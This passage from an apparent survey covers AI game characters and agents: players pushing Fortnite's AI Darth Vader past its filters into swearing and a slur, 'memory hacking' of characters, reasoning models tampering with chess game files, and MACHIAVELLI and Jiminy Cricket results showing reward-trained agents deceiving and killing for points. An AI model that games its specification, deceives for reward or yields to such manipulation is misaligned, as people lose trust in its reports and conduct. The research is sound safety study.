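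None of the 12 items measured whether Chibitea kept to its role. In a separate test with fixed player messages, the emotion version told its partner early on that their happiness mattered most, "even if it means letting go", although Chibitea was supposed to be fighting to save the relationship. A person might well say this, and Croissant and colleagues regard such mixed feelings as a sign of more complex emotion. A character can therefore become more believable while following its designer's instructions less closely, so the two are better tested separately.

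### Darth Vader joins the squad

Only researchers, paid raters and a few dozen volunteers encountered these characters. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, an online game in which players fight to be the last ones standing. Players could recruit him to their squad and hold down a button to speak to him. According to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a voice model from the company ElevenLabs generated his dialogue. He sounded like James Earl Jones, the actor who had voiced him in the films and died in 2024. Jones's family had agreed to this.

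Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear almost at once. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes a clip in which a player cursed at him and he cursed back. In another, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic said he had been replying to a player's prompt about something else, and that it had changed the game so he wouldn't answer that way again.

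Epic released a fix for the swearing within 30 minutes, according to a statement in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. That is fast for a game of this size, but both fixes came after players had found the problem and shared the clips. Epic's promise that it "shouldn't happen again" covered only problems it already knew about.

Some of the awkward replies were in character, so staying in role was part of the problem. When a player asked Vader whether he spoke Spanish, he called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders", which insults Spanish speakers. Standing beside a Jeep that was in the game under an official licence, he told another player that he saw little purpose in it and that the Force was a far more potent ally. That reply was unlikely to please Jeep, but both are things a contemptuous warlord would say.

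Vader had limits from the start. Epic told Game File that its instructions and filters were meant to prevent responses that broke the game's community rules or could harm players. Someone who looked through the game's code found bans on sexual and romantic language, politics, negative comments about bodies and several other subjects. If a player kept trying to make him break the rules, Vader would leave the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again that session. The feature stayed off for children until a parent agreed to it.

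Having Darth Vader leave the squad is a good solution because he would walk out on a disrespectful apprentice. The player loses a companion, but the story still makes sense. In the café game, by contrast, triggering the moderation filter ended the game.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected for a different reason, and on 19 May it filed an unfair labour practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions. The union said it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital copies of their voices, but that other members had previously earned money by imitating Vader in video games. It accused the company of replacing these actors' work without giving notice or bargaining over terms. The family's consent doesn't resolve this complaint, because the family could agree only to the use of Jones's voice.

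### From one villain to thousands of characters

A few weeks later, Epic announced that it would share the technology with people who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite. Epic released a trial version of the tool in April 2026, and creators could publish islands with talking characters from July 30, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). Epic also gave 36 existing Fortnite characters consistent voices and personalities, using recordings from actors who had agreed to this.

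A company can rewrite the instructions for a single character like Vader by hand whenever it misbehaves. It can't do that for every character that thousands of creators invent, so Epic also had to set rules for the creators. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) prohibits them from building characters that give medical or mental health guidance, act as romantic partners, or are designed to get around the filters. Creators who break the rules can be banned. Chibitea's café would be against the rules in Fortnite, although it was a harmless game about a difficult conversation.

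Epic's documentation, *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, adds that characters direct players who express thoughts of self-harm to professional help. Here the designers want the character to step out of its role. The characters answer only in English. Players can report a bad reply, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation. These reports help Epic find failures that nobody has filmed, but only if players dislike the reply enough to report it. Neither page gives figures on how often characters break the rules.

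### Why staying in role differs from winning

An agent that plays Pokémon has one aim and usually loses only some time when it makes a bad move, but a talking character has several conflicting aims. Vader had to be menacing without insulting the players, talk freely without discussing politics, and remain a plausible *Star Wars* character in a game that also has Jeeps. No score combines these demands, and a designer would have trouble writing one because the right balance depends on who is asking and why.

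Average performance also matters less for a character than for an agent that plays to win. An agent that wins 99 of 100 games is strong, but if a character gives 99 good replies and then a slur, people will remember the slur. In the policy $\pi(a \mid h, g)$, an agent that plays to win needs good actions for the histories $h$ that usually occur in the game. A character needs acceptable replies for every history that a player might produce, and some players search for the history that leads to the worst reply.

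Testing in advance can't cover everything players might say. Epic's editor lets creators try out a character in a text chat or generate answers in bulk. A character that breaks the rules in 0.3 percent of replies would still show no errors in a test of 1,000 replies about one time in 20, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. Over a million replies to players, that character would break the rules around 3,000 times. The real number could be higher, because the creator's questions are probably less provocative than the players'.

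Long conversations also make a role harder to keep. If the role description is 300 words long and an hour of talk adds 6,000, the description makes up less than 5 percent of what the model reads, and the player wrote much of the rest. Park and colleagues warn of "memory hacking", in which a player uses carefully chosen words to convince a character that something happened when it didn't. A character that remembers players between sessions would carry the false memory into later ones.

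Research on these problems is less advanced than research on playing games. Luo and colleagues conclude in their survey that evaluation is most standardised for playing games with clear limits, and that less evidence supports systems that keep adapting to players during a game. A useful experiment would put the same character through the same hours of pressure, removing one limit at a time, and count how often it left its role, contradicted the plot or broke a rule.

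### What each limit costs the player

The simplest limit is a set of fixed facts. A Fortnite creator describes who a character is, as crowdworkers did when they wrote personas for LIGHT's characters. Epic Games' *Using the Prompt Editor Tool in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* shows separate fields for personality and knowledge, and the game can update the character's instructions during play, for example with the player's current statistics. Players can still ask about anything, and the character may not keep to the facts, because they are only text in the model's input. Isabella had accurate information about Sam's campaign but still invented an announcement. That did no harm in Smallville, but in a detective game an invented alibi could make the mystery impossible to solve.

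Limits on actions are much firmer. In Fortnite, a creator can have the model fill in a structured output, such as the status of a mission, which the game then uses to trigger an event. In an example from Epic Games, a player who wants to enter a tournament must reach a certain level and convince a character that they are worthy before the city gates open. If ordinary code checks the level, a beginner can't get in by persuasion alone, because persuasion affects only the part of the decision that the designer left to the model. IF:CARGO, a game described by Luo and colleagues, works in a similar way. Players state rules in ordinary language, the model translates them into a restricted set of commands, and the game engine checks each command before carrying it out.

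Players can say anything to a character, but they can change only what the designer foresaw. A guard might agree to abandon his post and join a player's quest, then stay where he is because the game has no action for leaving. A designer can reduce this problem by telling the model which actions exist, so that the guard refuses instead of agreeing to something he can't do.

Filters check what the character is about to say. They can catch a banned word however the player prompted it, but they also block harmless replies. If 100 out of 100,000 replies break the rules, a filter that catches 99 percent of the bad replies and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 99 bad replies and 999 good ones. Losing acceptable messages mattered less for CICERO, which could write another or stay silent, than it does for Vader, because a player who has just asked him a question is waiting for an answer.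 Filters are also poor at judging tone. The remark about Spanish contains no offensive word, and a filter strict enough to block it would probably remove most of Vader's distinctive voice.

The last option is to change the model. Epic's documentation now says the company runs its own language models for these characters, whereas in April it was using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Epic doesn't give their size or say how it trained them. In general, a studio that runs its own model can decide when to change it, so a supplier's update won't suddenly change a character. The studio can also train the model to refuse requests in character, or to be less agreeable than an assistant.

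A small model is also usually cheaper and faster, which matters when players talk for hours. Simulating 25 characters for two days cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars in 2023. Croissant and colleagues also expect that some studios won't want to use the most powerful models, and see their added emotion step as a way to improve the results of weaker ones, although it requires an extra model call before every reply. A small model will probably have less breadth, though. Training on a narrow set of conversations can weaken a model's other abilities, as SIMA 2's lower scores in mathematics and science suggest, and a character that handles the expected questions well may have little to say when a player asks about something its designers never considered.

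## MACHIAVELLI: when the score rewards harmful choices

A text adventure, unlike a talking character, usually has a score that a developer can train an agent to raise. But the score may leave out something the developer cares about. If a game gives ten points for getting into an archive and none for honesty, the agent learns the most reliable way in, which may be lying to the guard.

Specification gaming is when an agent satisfies the score but not the intentions of the person who wrote it. It happens because a score counts a few things that a program can check, while its author also wants many things they never wrote down. In 2025, Palisade Research found that reasoning models told to win at chess often tampered with the game instead of playing it, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026)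 found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies, and found that training a model to reason by reinforcement learning substantially increases it.

Nobody who asks an agent to win at chess wants it to edit the game files. The intended behavior is less clear in story games, because the game's writer and the researcher may want different things. The writer may have included a profitable betrayal to tempt the player. A researcher who uses the writer's score as a training reward probably doesn't want an agent that betrays people. An agent that betrays someone for points is gaming the researcher's specification, even though it is playing the game as the writer intended.

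### Labels in the source code

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, measured how often a game's score conflicts with ordinary morality. They used 25 Infocom text adventures, which TextQuests later used to test progress. A team of students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every place where the player could do something morally significant. The labels therefore cover acts that no test player tried.

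Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. The students marked an act if it was significant under any of five traditions, including law and utilitarianism. They labeled it bad if anything about it was bad, whether or not the circumstances justified it.

The team also wrote expert walkthroughs that reach the maximum score with little unnecessary harm. Even in these, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard. Another gives nothing for helping an old man, and a third imposes the same penalty for torture as for ruffling some leaves.

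Hendrycks and colleagues then tried to make an agent behave better without changing the score. Their agent used GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest commands, and a second network learned a value $Q(c,a)$ for each one, an estimate of the points that command $a$ would eventually bring in situation $c$. They added what they call an artificial conscience, a language model trained to recognise immoral acts, and changed the values to

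$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau].$$

Here $f(a)$ is the conscience's score for how immoral the command is, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, stealing a lamp has a value of 6 and asking for it has a value of 3. With $\gamma = 10$, as in the experiments, the value of stealing drops to −4, so the agent asks for the lamp.

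The conscience reduced the average immorality score per game by 39 percent, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The figure of 64 percent in the paper's text doesn't match its table.) Progress hardly changed, going from 3.68 to 3.64 percent of the available points. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a conscience can steer an agent without sacrificing performance.

This conclusion is weak because the agents made very little progress in the games. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an average immorality score of 14.12, so finishing evidently requires some harm. An agent that completes less than 4 percent of a game has rarely had to choose between progress and good behaviour.

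The experiment is better evidence that the penalty works when the labels are right. When the true labels replaced the conscience, immorality fell to 0.13. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each immoral act lowered immorality only to 1.26, even with the true labels. But this later deduction can take the act's consequences into account, whereas the conscience's label depends only on the command's wording.

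### 134 stories with a list of choices

Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list, so it never has to guess which commands the game accepts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that each choice leads to one fixed next scene, and that scene's labels also serve as labels for the choice.

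The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing, killing and broken promises. Four further measures track the agent's power through its physical impact, economic impact, social influence and effect on people's well-being. Another label, disutility, marks choices that leave other characters worse off.

Students could label 25 games by hand, but labelling half a million scenes that way would take far too long. Pan and colleagues therefore had a language model write the labels and checked them against human annotations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold-standard labels as the combined judgement of a set of experts. That probably refers to the smaller sample used to check the model's labels, since experts could hardly have read every scene.

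Harm scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random, whose average over 1,000 playthroughs is set to 100. If the random agent deceives somebody 20 times per game and another agent does so 28 times, the second agent scores 140 for deception. Some stories offer many more chances to lie than others, and this scaling adjusts for that. It doesn't adjust for playthrough length, so an agent that survives longer can score higher because it has more time to do harm.

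### What training on points does

Mujtaba and colleagues at Kitware tested several agents on ten of the games. They trained a separate agent for each game, with points as the only reward, and compared these agents with prompted language models and the steering methods described below. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are relative to the random agent.

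| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Trained on points with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Trained on points, then shaped, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Trained on points, then shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Trained on points, then shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
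| Language model asked for points | 12.8 | 104 | 107 | 81 |
| Language model asked to be good | 12.4 | 97 | 108 | 77 |
| Choices made with the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 30 |

The agent trained to earn points scored about two and a half times as many as the random agent and committed 62 percent more violations. Harmful choices often lead to points in these stories, and the reward did not penalize them, though it gave the agent no reason to prefer harm for its own sake.

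The results differed widely between games. For deception, the standard deviation across the ten games was 139, about as large as the average, so training on points must have made some agents much more deceptive and others hardly more deceptive.

### Asking the model to be good

The easiest way to steer a language model is to change its instructions. Mujtaba and colleagues used LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, whereas Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4. One prompt listed the game's achievements and asked for the action that would complete as many as possible and maximise points. The other told the model to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm anyone, and not to be greedy or power-hungry.

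With the moral prompt, violations fell from 104 to 97 and points from 12.8 to 12.4. The small drop in points doesn't show that good behaviour has little effect on score, because the random agent already earned 12.0 and the model had few points to lose. The moral prompt also left out the list of achievements, so the model only had to choose the action that best matched the good behaviour, not balance two aims. Since it scored about the same without being told to pursue achievements, it probably wasn't pursuing points effectively to begin with.

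The effect on behaviour was uneven too. Stealing fell from 91 to 80, but spying rose from 105 to 112. Deception stayed the same even though the prompt expressly said not to lie. These results are weak evidence about stronger models, which play better and follow instructions more reliably.

### A penalty during training

Another agent learned with an artificial conscience like the one in Jiminy Cricket. During training, the software lowered the value of any choice the conscience rated harmful enough. The agent's score fell by only two points from 29.7, or about 7 percent, while its violations fell from 162 to 106.

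The agents here earned a substantial number of points, so this is better evidence than the Jiminy Cricket experiment that an agent can do much less harm and still score nearly as well. The penalised agent probably found other ways to earn the same points, since it could practise for 50,000 steps with the penalty in place.

The drawback is that a developer has to decide what counts as harm before training. If the developer later wants an agent that may trespass but must never lie, they have to train another one.

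### Changing the policy during play

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to avoid this retraining. Their method, test-time policy shaping, leaves the trained agent alone and changes the probabilities of its actions while it plays. For each kind of harm, they trained a classifier, a small language model that reads a scene and an action and estimates whether the action involves that harm. At each choice, the software mixes two sets of probabilities:

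$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a).$$

$P_{\text{RL}}(a)$ comes from the trained agent, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values. $P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$ comes from the classifier and is highest for the actions it rates least harmful. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the classifier's weight. At 0 the agent plays as before, and at 1 the classifier alone determines its choices.

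Suppose the agent's goal is to enter the archive, and it can lie to the guard, ask for permission or leave. Lying earns 10 points, asking earns 4 on average and leaving earns none. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the guard | 70% | 37% | 4% |
| Ask for permission | 20% | 34% | 48% |
| Leave | 10% | 29% | 48% |
| Average points | 7.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

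For lying, the middle column is $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.37$. Shaping nearly halves the chance of a lie, though lying is still the most likely action. It also nearly triples the chance that the agent walks away, because asking and walking away are equally honest and the classifier's output doesn't depend on points.

The loss is more wasteful when honesty isn't at stake, because it benefits nobody. If the agent is choosing among three roads, a deception classifier should give each a probability of about a third. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that would have taken the best road 70 percent of the time takes it only 52 percent of the time.

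This probably explains much of the drop in points in the real games. The shaped agents lost 35 percent of their points at $\alpha = 0.2$, 47 percent at 0.5 and 60 percent at 1, which left them no better at scoring than the random agent. Part of the fall in violations may have the same cause. Making an agent's choices more random should move its harm score towards 100, because the random agent's score is 100 by definition. A useful control, missing from the results, would mix the trained agent's probabilities with equal probabilities for every action.

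Randomness can't explain scores well below 100, though. Agents shaped to avoid deception scored 79 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and agents shaped to avoid killing scored 50 at $\alpha = 1$. The classifiers steered the agents away from the harm they were meant to detect.

### Which method worked best?

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their shaped agents behave more ethically than both the penalised agent and the language models. This is often true for a single kind of harm. But the penalised agent does better on total violations relative to points. It had about as many violations as the shaped agents at $\alpha = 0.2$ (106), but earned 27.7 percent of the points, compared with their 19.2 percent.

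That comparison is a little unfair to shaping, because each shaped agent was steered away from only one kind of harm, while the penalty covered them all. Shaping can also combine several classifiers, but it weights them equally, so each has less influence on the choice. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that a real application would need to rank some harms above others.

Avoiding one harm can also encourage another. Killing, physical harm and stealing tended to rise and fall together, but an agent that killed less would often deceive and spy more, probably because the stories offer milder wrongs as alternatives, such as tricking a guard instead of killing him. Most people would prefer the milder wrongs, but a developer who measured only killing wouldn't notice that they had increased.

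The classifiers raised many false alarms. Judging from its reported scores, only about one in nine of the actions the killing classifier flagged involved killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious, whereas a missed killing defeats the classifier's purpose. But caution lowers the agent's score, and so many false alarms will often steer the agent away from harmless actions.

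Shaping can also make agents more harmful. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the sign of the classifier's scores, agents that had trained with the penalty caused more harm. At $\alpha = 0.8$, their deception score rose to 162, higher than that of the agent trained on points alone. The researchers present this as useful flexibility when the original training aimed at the wrong thing. It also means that anyone who can change this part of the harness can undo the agent's moral training without changing the model.

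### Harm scores in TextQuests

TextQuests gives more recent evidence about language models. Phan and colleagues told the models to finish the game and didn't mention harm. They used the Jiminy Cricket labels to add up the seriousness of each model's harmful actions over 500 steps, then averaged the totals over the 25 games. A score of 18 equals six murders or nine thefts per game.

| Model | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
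|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| o3 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score, but it also made the least progress, at 4.8 percent without hints. A model that never gets past the first few rooms has few opportunities to harm anyone, so its low score isn't evidence that it avoids harmful choices.

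Comparing Grok 4 with o3 avoids this problem, because the two made almost the same progress with and without hints. Grok 4 did 63 percent more harm than o3 without hints and 83 percent more with them, so much of its harm was unnecessary for the progress it made.

Harm also continued after progress stalled. When Phan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro play 800 steps instead of 500, its progress without hints rose by only two points, but its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. It did more harm in the last 300 steps than in the first 500. This may be because a stuck player starts trying everything, including attacking people and breaking things. GPT-5's harm score rose much less, from 17.2 to 26.2.

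Separate harm scores for the models of 2026 don't seem to be public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that includes MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, 33.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. But that average also includes results on overconfidence, jailbreaks and dangerous biology questions, so it doesn't show how the model behaved in the games.

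### Villainy by design

Some stories are meant to reward bad behaviour. The hero of *Undercover Agent*, one of the ten games in the 2025 experiments, can presumably hardly avoid deceiving people, and the definition of deception also covers white lies and impersonation. Even the agent that used the true labels to avoid deception scored 34, partly because some scenes offer only harmful choices. The right target for an agent is therefore well above zero, but its exact value is unknown.

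Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They are concerned with training on large numbers of games, where an agent learns from the points regardless of what the writer meant by them. They suggest that people may have to rescore such games before training agents on them. Their concern justifies measuring the conflict between score and morality, but it doesn't make every labelled act a fault in the agent.

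### Whose labels?

Any fixed set of moral labels reflects somebody's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they drew on several ethical traditions when labelling Jiminy Cricket. They describe the labels as a first look, not unchanging moral truths, and say that nobody should use them in a deployed system. They also encourage others to label the same scenes according to different norms.

Another problem is that MACHIAVELLI's labels depend on the language model that wrote them. If that model recognised blunt lies but missed subtle manipulation, an agent that switched from lying to manipulating would appear to improve. Mujtaba and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal this, because they trained their classifiers on the benchmark's annotations and then scored the agents on the same benchmark. A classifier that had learned to miss subtle manipulation would still appear to work. Having several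 different models relabel a sample of scenes would show whether the ranking of agents depends on the labeller.

### Fiction and real conduct

A person who robs a merchant in a game isn't likely to rob a shop, and a language model trained on thousands of adventure stories may also treat a villainous choice as part of the genre. Mujtaba and colleagues concede that games don't fully capture the complexity or consequences of real decisions. Good scores may also fail to predict how a model behaves outside the game. In a story with an obvious moral dilemma, a model may choose the kind option because such stories usually favour it, then behave differently in a task where nothing signals that honesty is at issue.

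The objection is weaker for the agents trained on points. They learned which choices earned points and had no concept of playing a character. The same thing could happen in any setting, fictional or not, where a developer rewards results without accounting for harm.

Researchers could test this question in language models by writing pairs of matching choices, such as lying to a guard in a story and lying to a customer in a simulated office job, and giving both to the same models. If the models that lied most in the stories also lied most in the simulated job, scores like those of Grok 4 and o3 would be useful warnings about how a model behaves at work.

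## Othello and chess: reading the board from inside a model

In TextQuests, models gave the wrong room for a matchbook they had dropped. Their answers don't show whether they had lost track of the matchbook or still encoded the right room but failed to use it. To find out, researchers would have to examine the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally.

Board games are a good place to learn how to interpret a model's activations, because the rules determine the whole position after every move. If a researcher claims that some pattern in the activations means "there is a black disc on E6", a program can check the claim in thousands of positions. Ordinary text rarely allows such a check, since nobody can list everything that is true at a given point in a novel.

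### A model that never sees the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the moves of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change squares several steps away.

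The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It receives a list of moves, each written as one token, and predicts the next. There are 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the middle, which have discs on them at the start. The input doesn't specify that D3 is next to E3, that there are two colours or even that there is a board.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

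The model might have learned a huge number of statistical regularities about which moves follow which. Or it might work out the position from the moves so far and use that position to find the legal next moves. It would then have at least part of a world model, an internal representation of the game's state and how moves change it.

### Probing 64 squares

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a fact from a model's activations. After each layer, Othello-GPT has a list of 512 numbers, $x$, for the latest move. A linear probe for one square multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get three scores, which it turns into probabilities for empty, black and white:

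$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

Here $W$ is a 3-by-512 table of weights, and softmax makes the three results positive and rescales them to sum to 1. Researchers train the probe, without changing the model, on positions where they know the true board, then test it on other positions.

Li and colleagues tried linear probes and slightly more complex nonlinear ones. The table shows the lowest error rate each kind reached at any layer.

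| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control because even its activations retain some trace of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself. The probe's success would then reveal little about the model. But on the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one. Training had evidently made the position much easier to read.

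### Changing one disc

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The activations might encode a disc's colour as a by-product, with no effect on the prediction.

To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black, then let the model finish its calculation. They left the input moves unchanged. If the model uses this representation, it should now predict moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers still used unedited information and partly undid the change.

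The test compares the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves. Each illegal move among the predictions counts as an error, as does each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, legal play couldn't produce the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The results on these impossible boards are the strongest evidence that the model uses the representation, because it can't have learned the right answers from similar games.

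Li and colleagues also changed the squares one at a time to see which ones affected a prediction. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. This encoding is convenient because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

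Suppose a black disc stays on D3 for two turns. Let $m$ be a number in the activations that is $+1$ when the disc is "mine" and $-1$ when it is "yours".

| Disc on D3 | Player to move | $m$ | Score of a linear probe for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | $+1$ | $b + w$ |
| Black | White | $-1$ | $b - w$ |
| White | Black | $-1$ | $b - w$ |
| White | White | $+1$ | $b + w$ |

The probe's weight $w$ and constant $b$ can take any values, but its score must be positive for a black disc and negative for a white one. The scores in the two black rows add up to $2b$, and so do the scores in the two white rows, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

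Information about whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe either. Let $c$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. Adding a term $vc$ to the score leaves both sums at $2b$, because $v$ cancels out in each pair. The nonlinear probes had worked because they could in effect multiply $m$ by $c$, and $m \times c$ is $+1$ for every black disc and $-1$ for every white one.

With the new categories, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent with the black and white categories. On average, about half the squares are empty during a game, so a probe would score roughly 75 percent if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest.

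Editing also became simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This is activation steering, which researchers have since tried on agents that act. The edited model made 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the earlier method. When the researchers erased a disc instead, it made 0.02.

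The first linear probes failed because people had chosen categories that seemed natural to them, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Chess and the strength of the players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The models read game records one character at a time. The larger model has 50 million parameters, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. It won 64 percent of its games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to its weakest level, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

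Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, choosing from 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side). On an untrained network, the figure was 74.7 percent. Othello-GPT had done worse when trained on championship games than on random ones, and Karvonen suspected that the championship dataset, with about 130,000 games, was too small. His results show that a model can learn the board from human games, but he didn't train on a smaller set to test whether size had been the problem.

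Karvonen then deleted a piece from the model's internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92.0 percent. The unedited model scored low mostly because it kept choosing moves for the missing piece. The edits weren't precise. In one example, removing a pawn also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct.

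Human players also differ in skill. A weak player is more likely to leave a queen undefended, so a model can predict the next move better if it can estimate the players' level. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, although the model's input didn't include ratings. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

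To test whether this estimate affected play, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. He added this skill vector to the larger model's activations or subtracted it from them, and had the model play 5,000 games in each condition. The table shows its win rate against the same level of Stockfish.

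| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence by itself, since almost any interference with a network can make it play worse. But interference can't easily explain why adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model predicts the sort of moves that weak players would make, and adding the vector restores some of the ability the model wasn't using. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill, which fits this explanation. However, the probe had only two classes, so it had to put these unusual games in one of them.

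If Karvonen is right, a model can play worse than it is able to. The more recent *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses probes and interventions to study how Maia-2, another model trained on human chess games, simulates players of different strengths.

### One board or many small rules?

Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, Othello-GPT's predictions often matched the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes had the whole board right. This became more common as the game went on. Yet editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model therefore seems to have more than one way to find a legal move. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal, so a cruder method may be enough.

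*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model works out the state of the board with many small rules, each covering a few squares. One rule applies when somebody plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't check who owns B4 and C4, and later layers correct the mistake.

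Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of these patterns, they found a single neuron in the middle layers that responded almost only when that pattern, or another that permits the same move, was on the board. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few turns. Singh, Wen and colleagues later automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025).

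Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model has also learned a compact algorithm. Commenters on the post questioned how sharply such an algorithm differs from a collection of local checks, since a tidy program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. Replaying the game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, which an 8-layer model can't do, so it has to make many checks at once.

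There is good evidence that the model works out the board with a collection of small, local rules rather than a tidy method. This is compatible with the claim the probes support, that the model represents the board. The method matters more for reliability, because local rules may not cover some rare positions. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps could explain the model's occasional illegal moves, but they didn't test this.

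### Good predictions from a bad map

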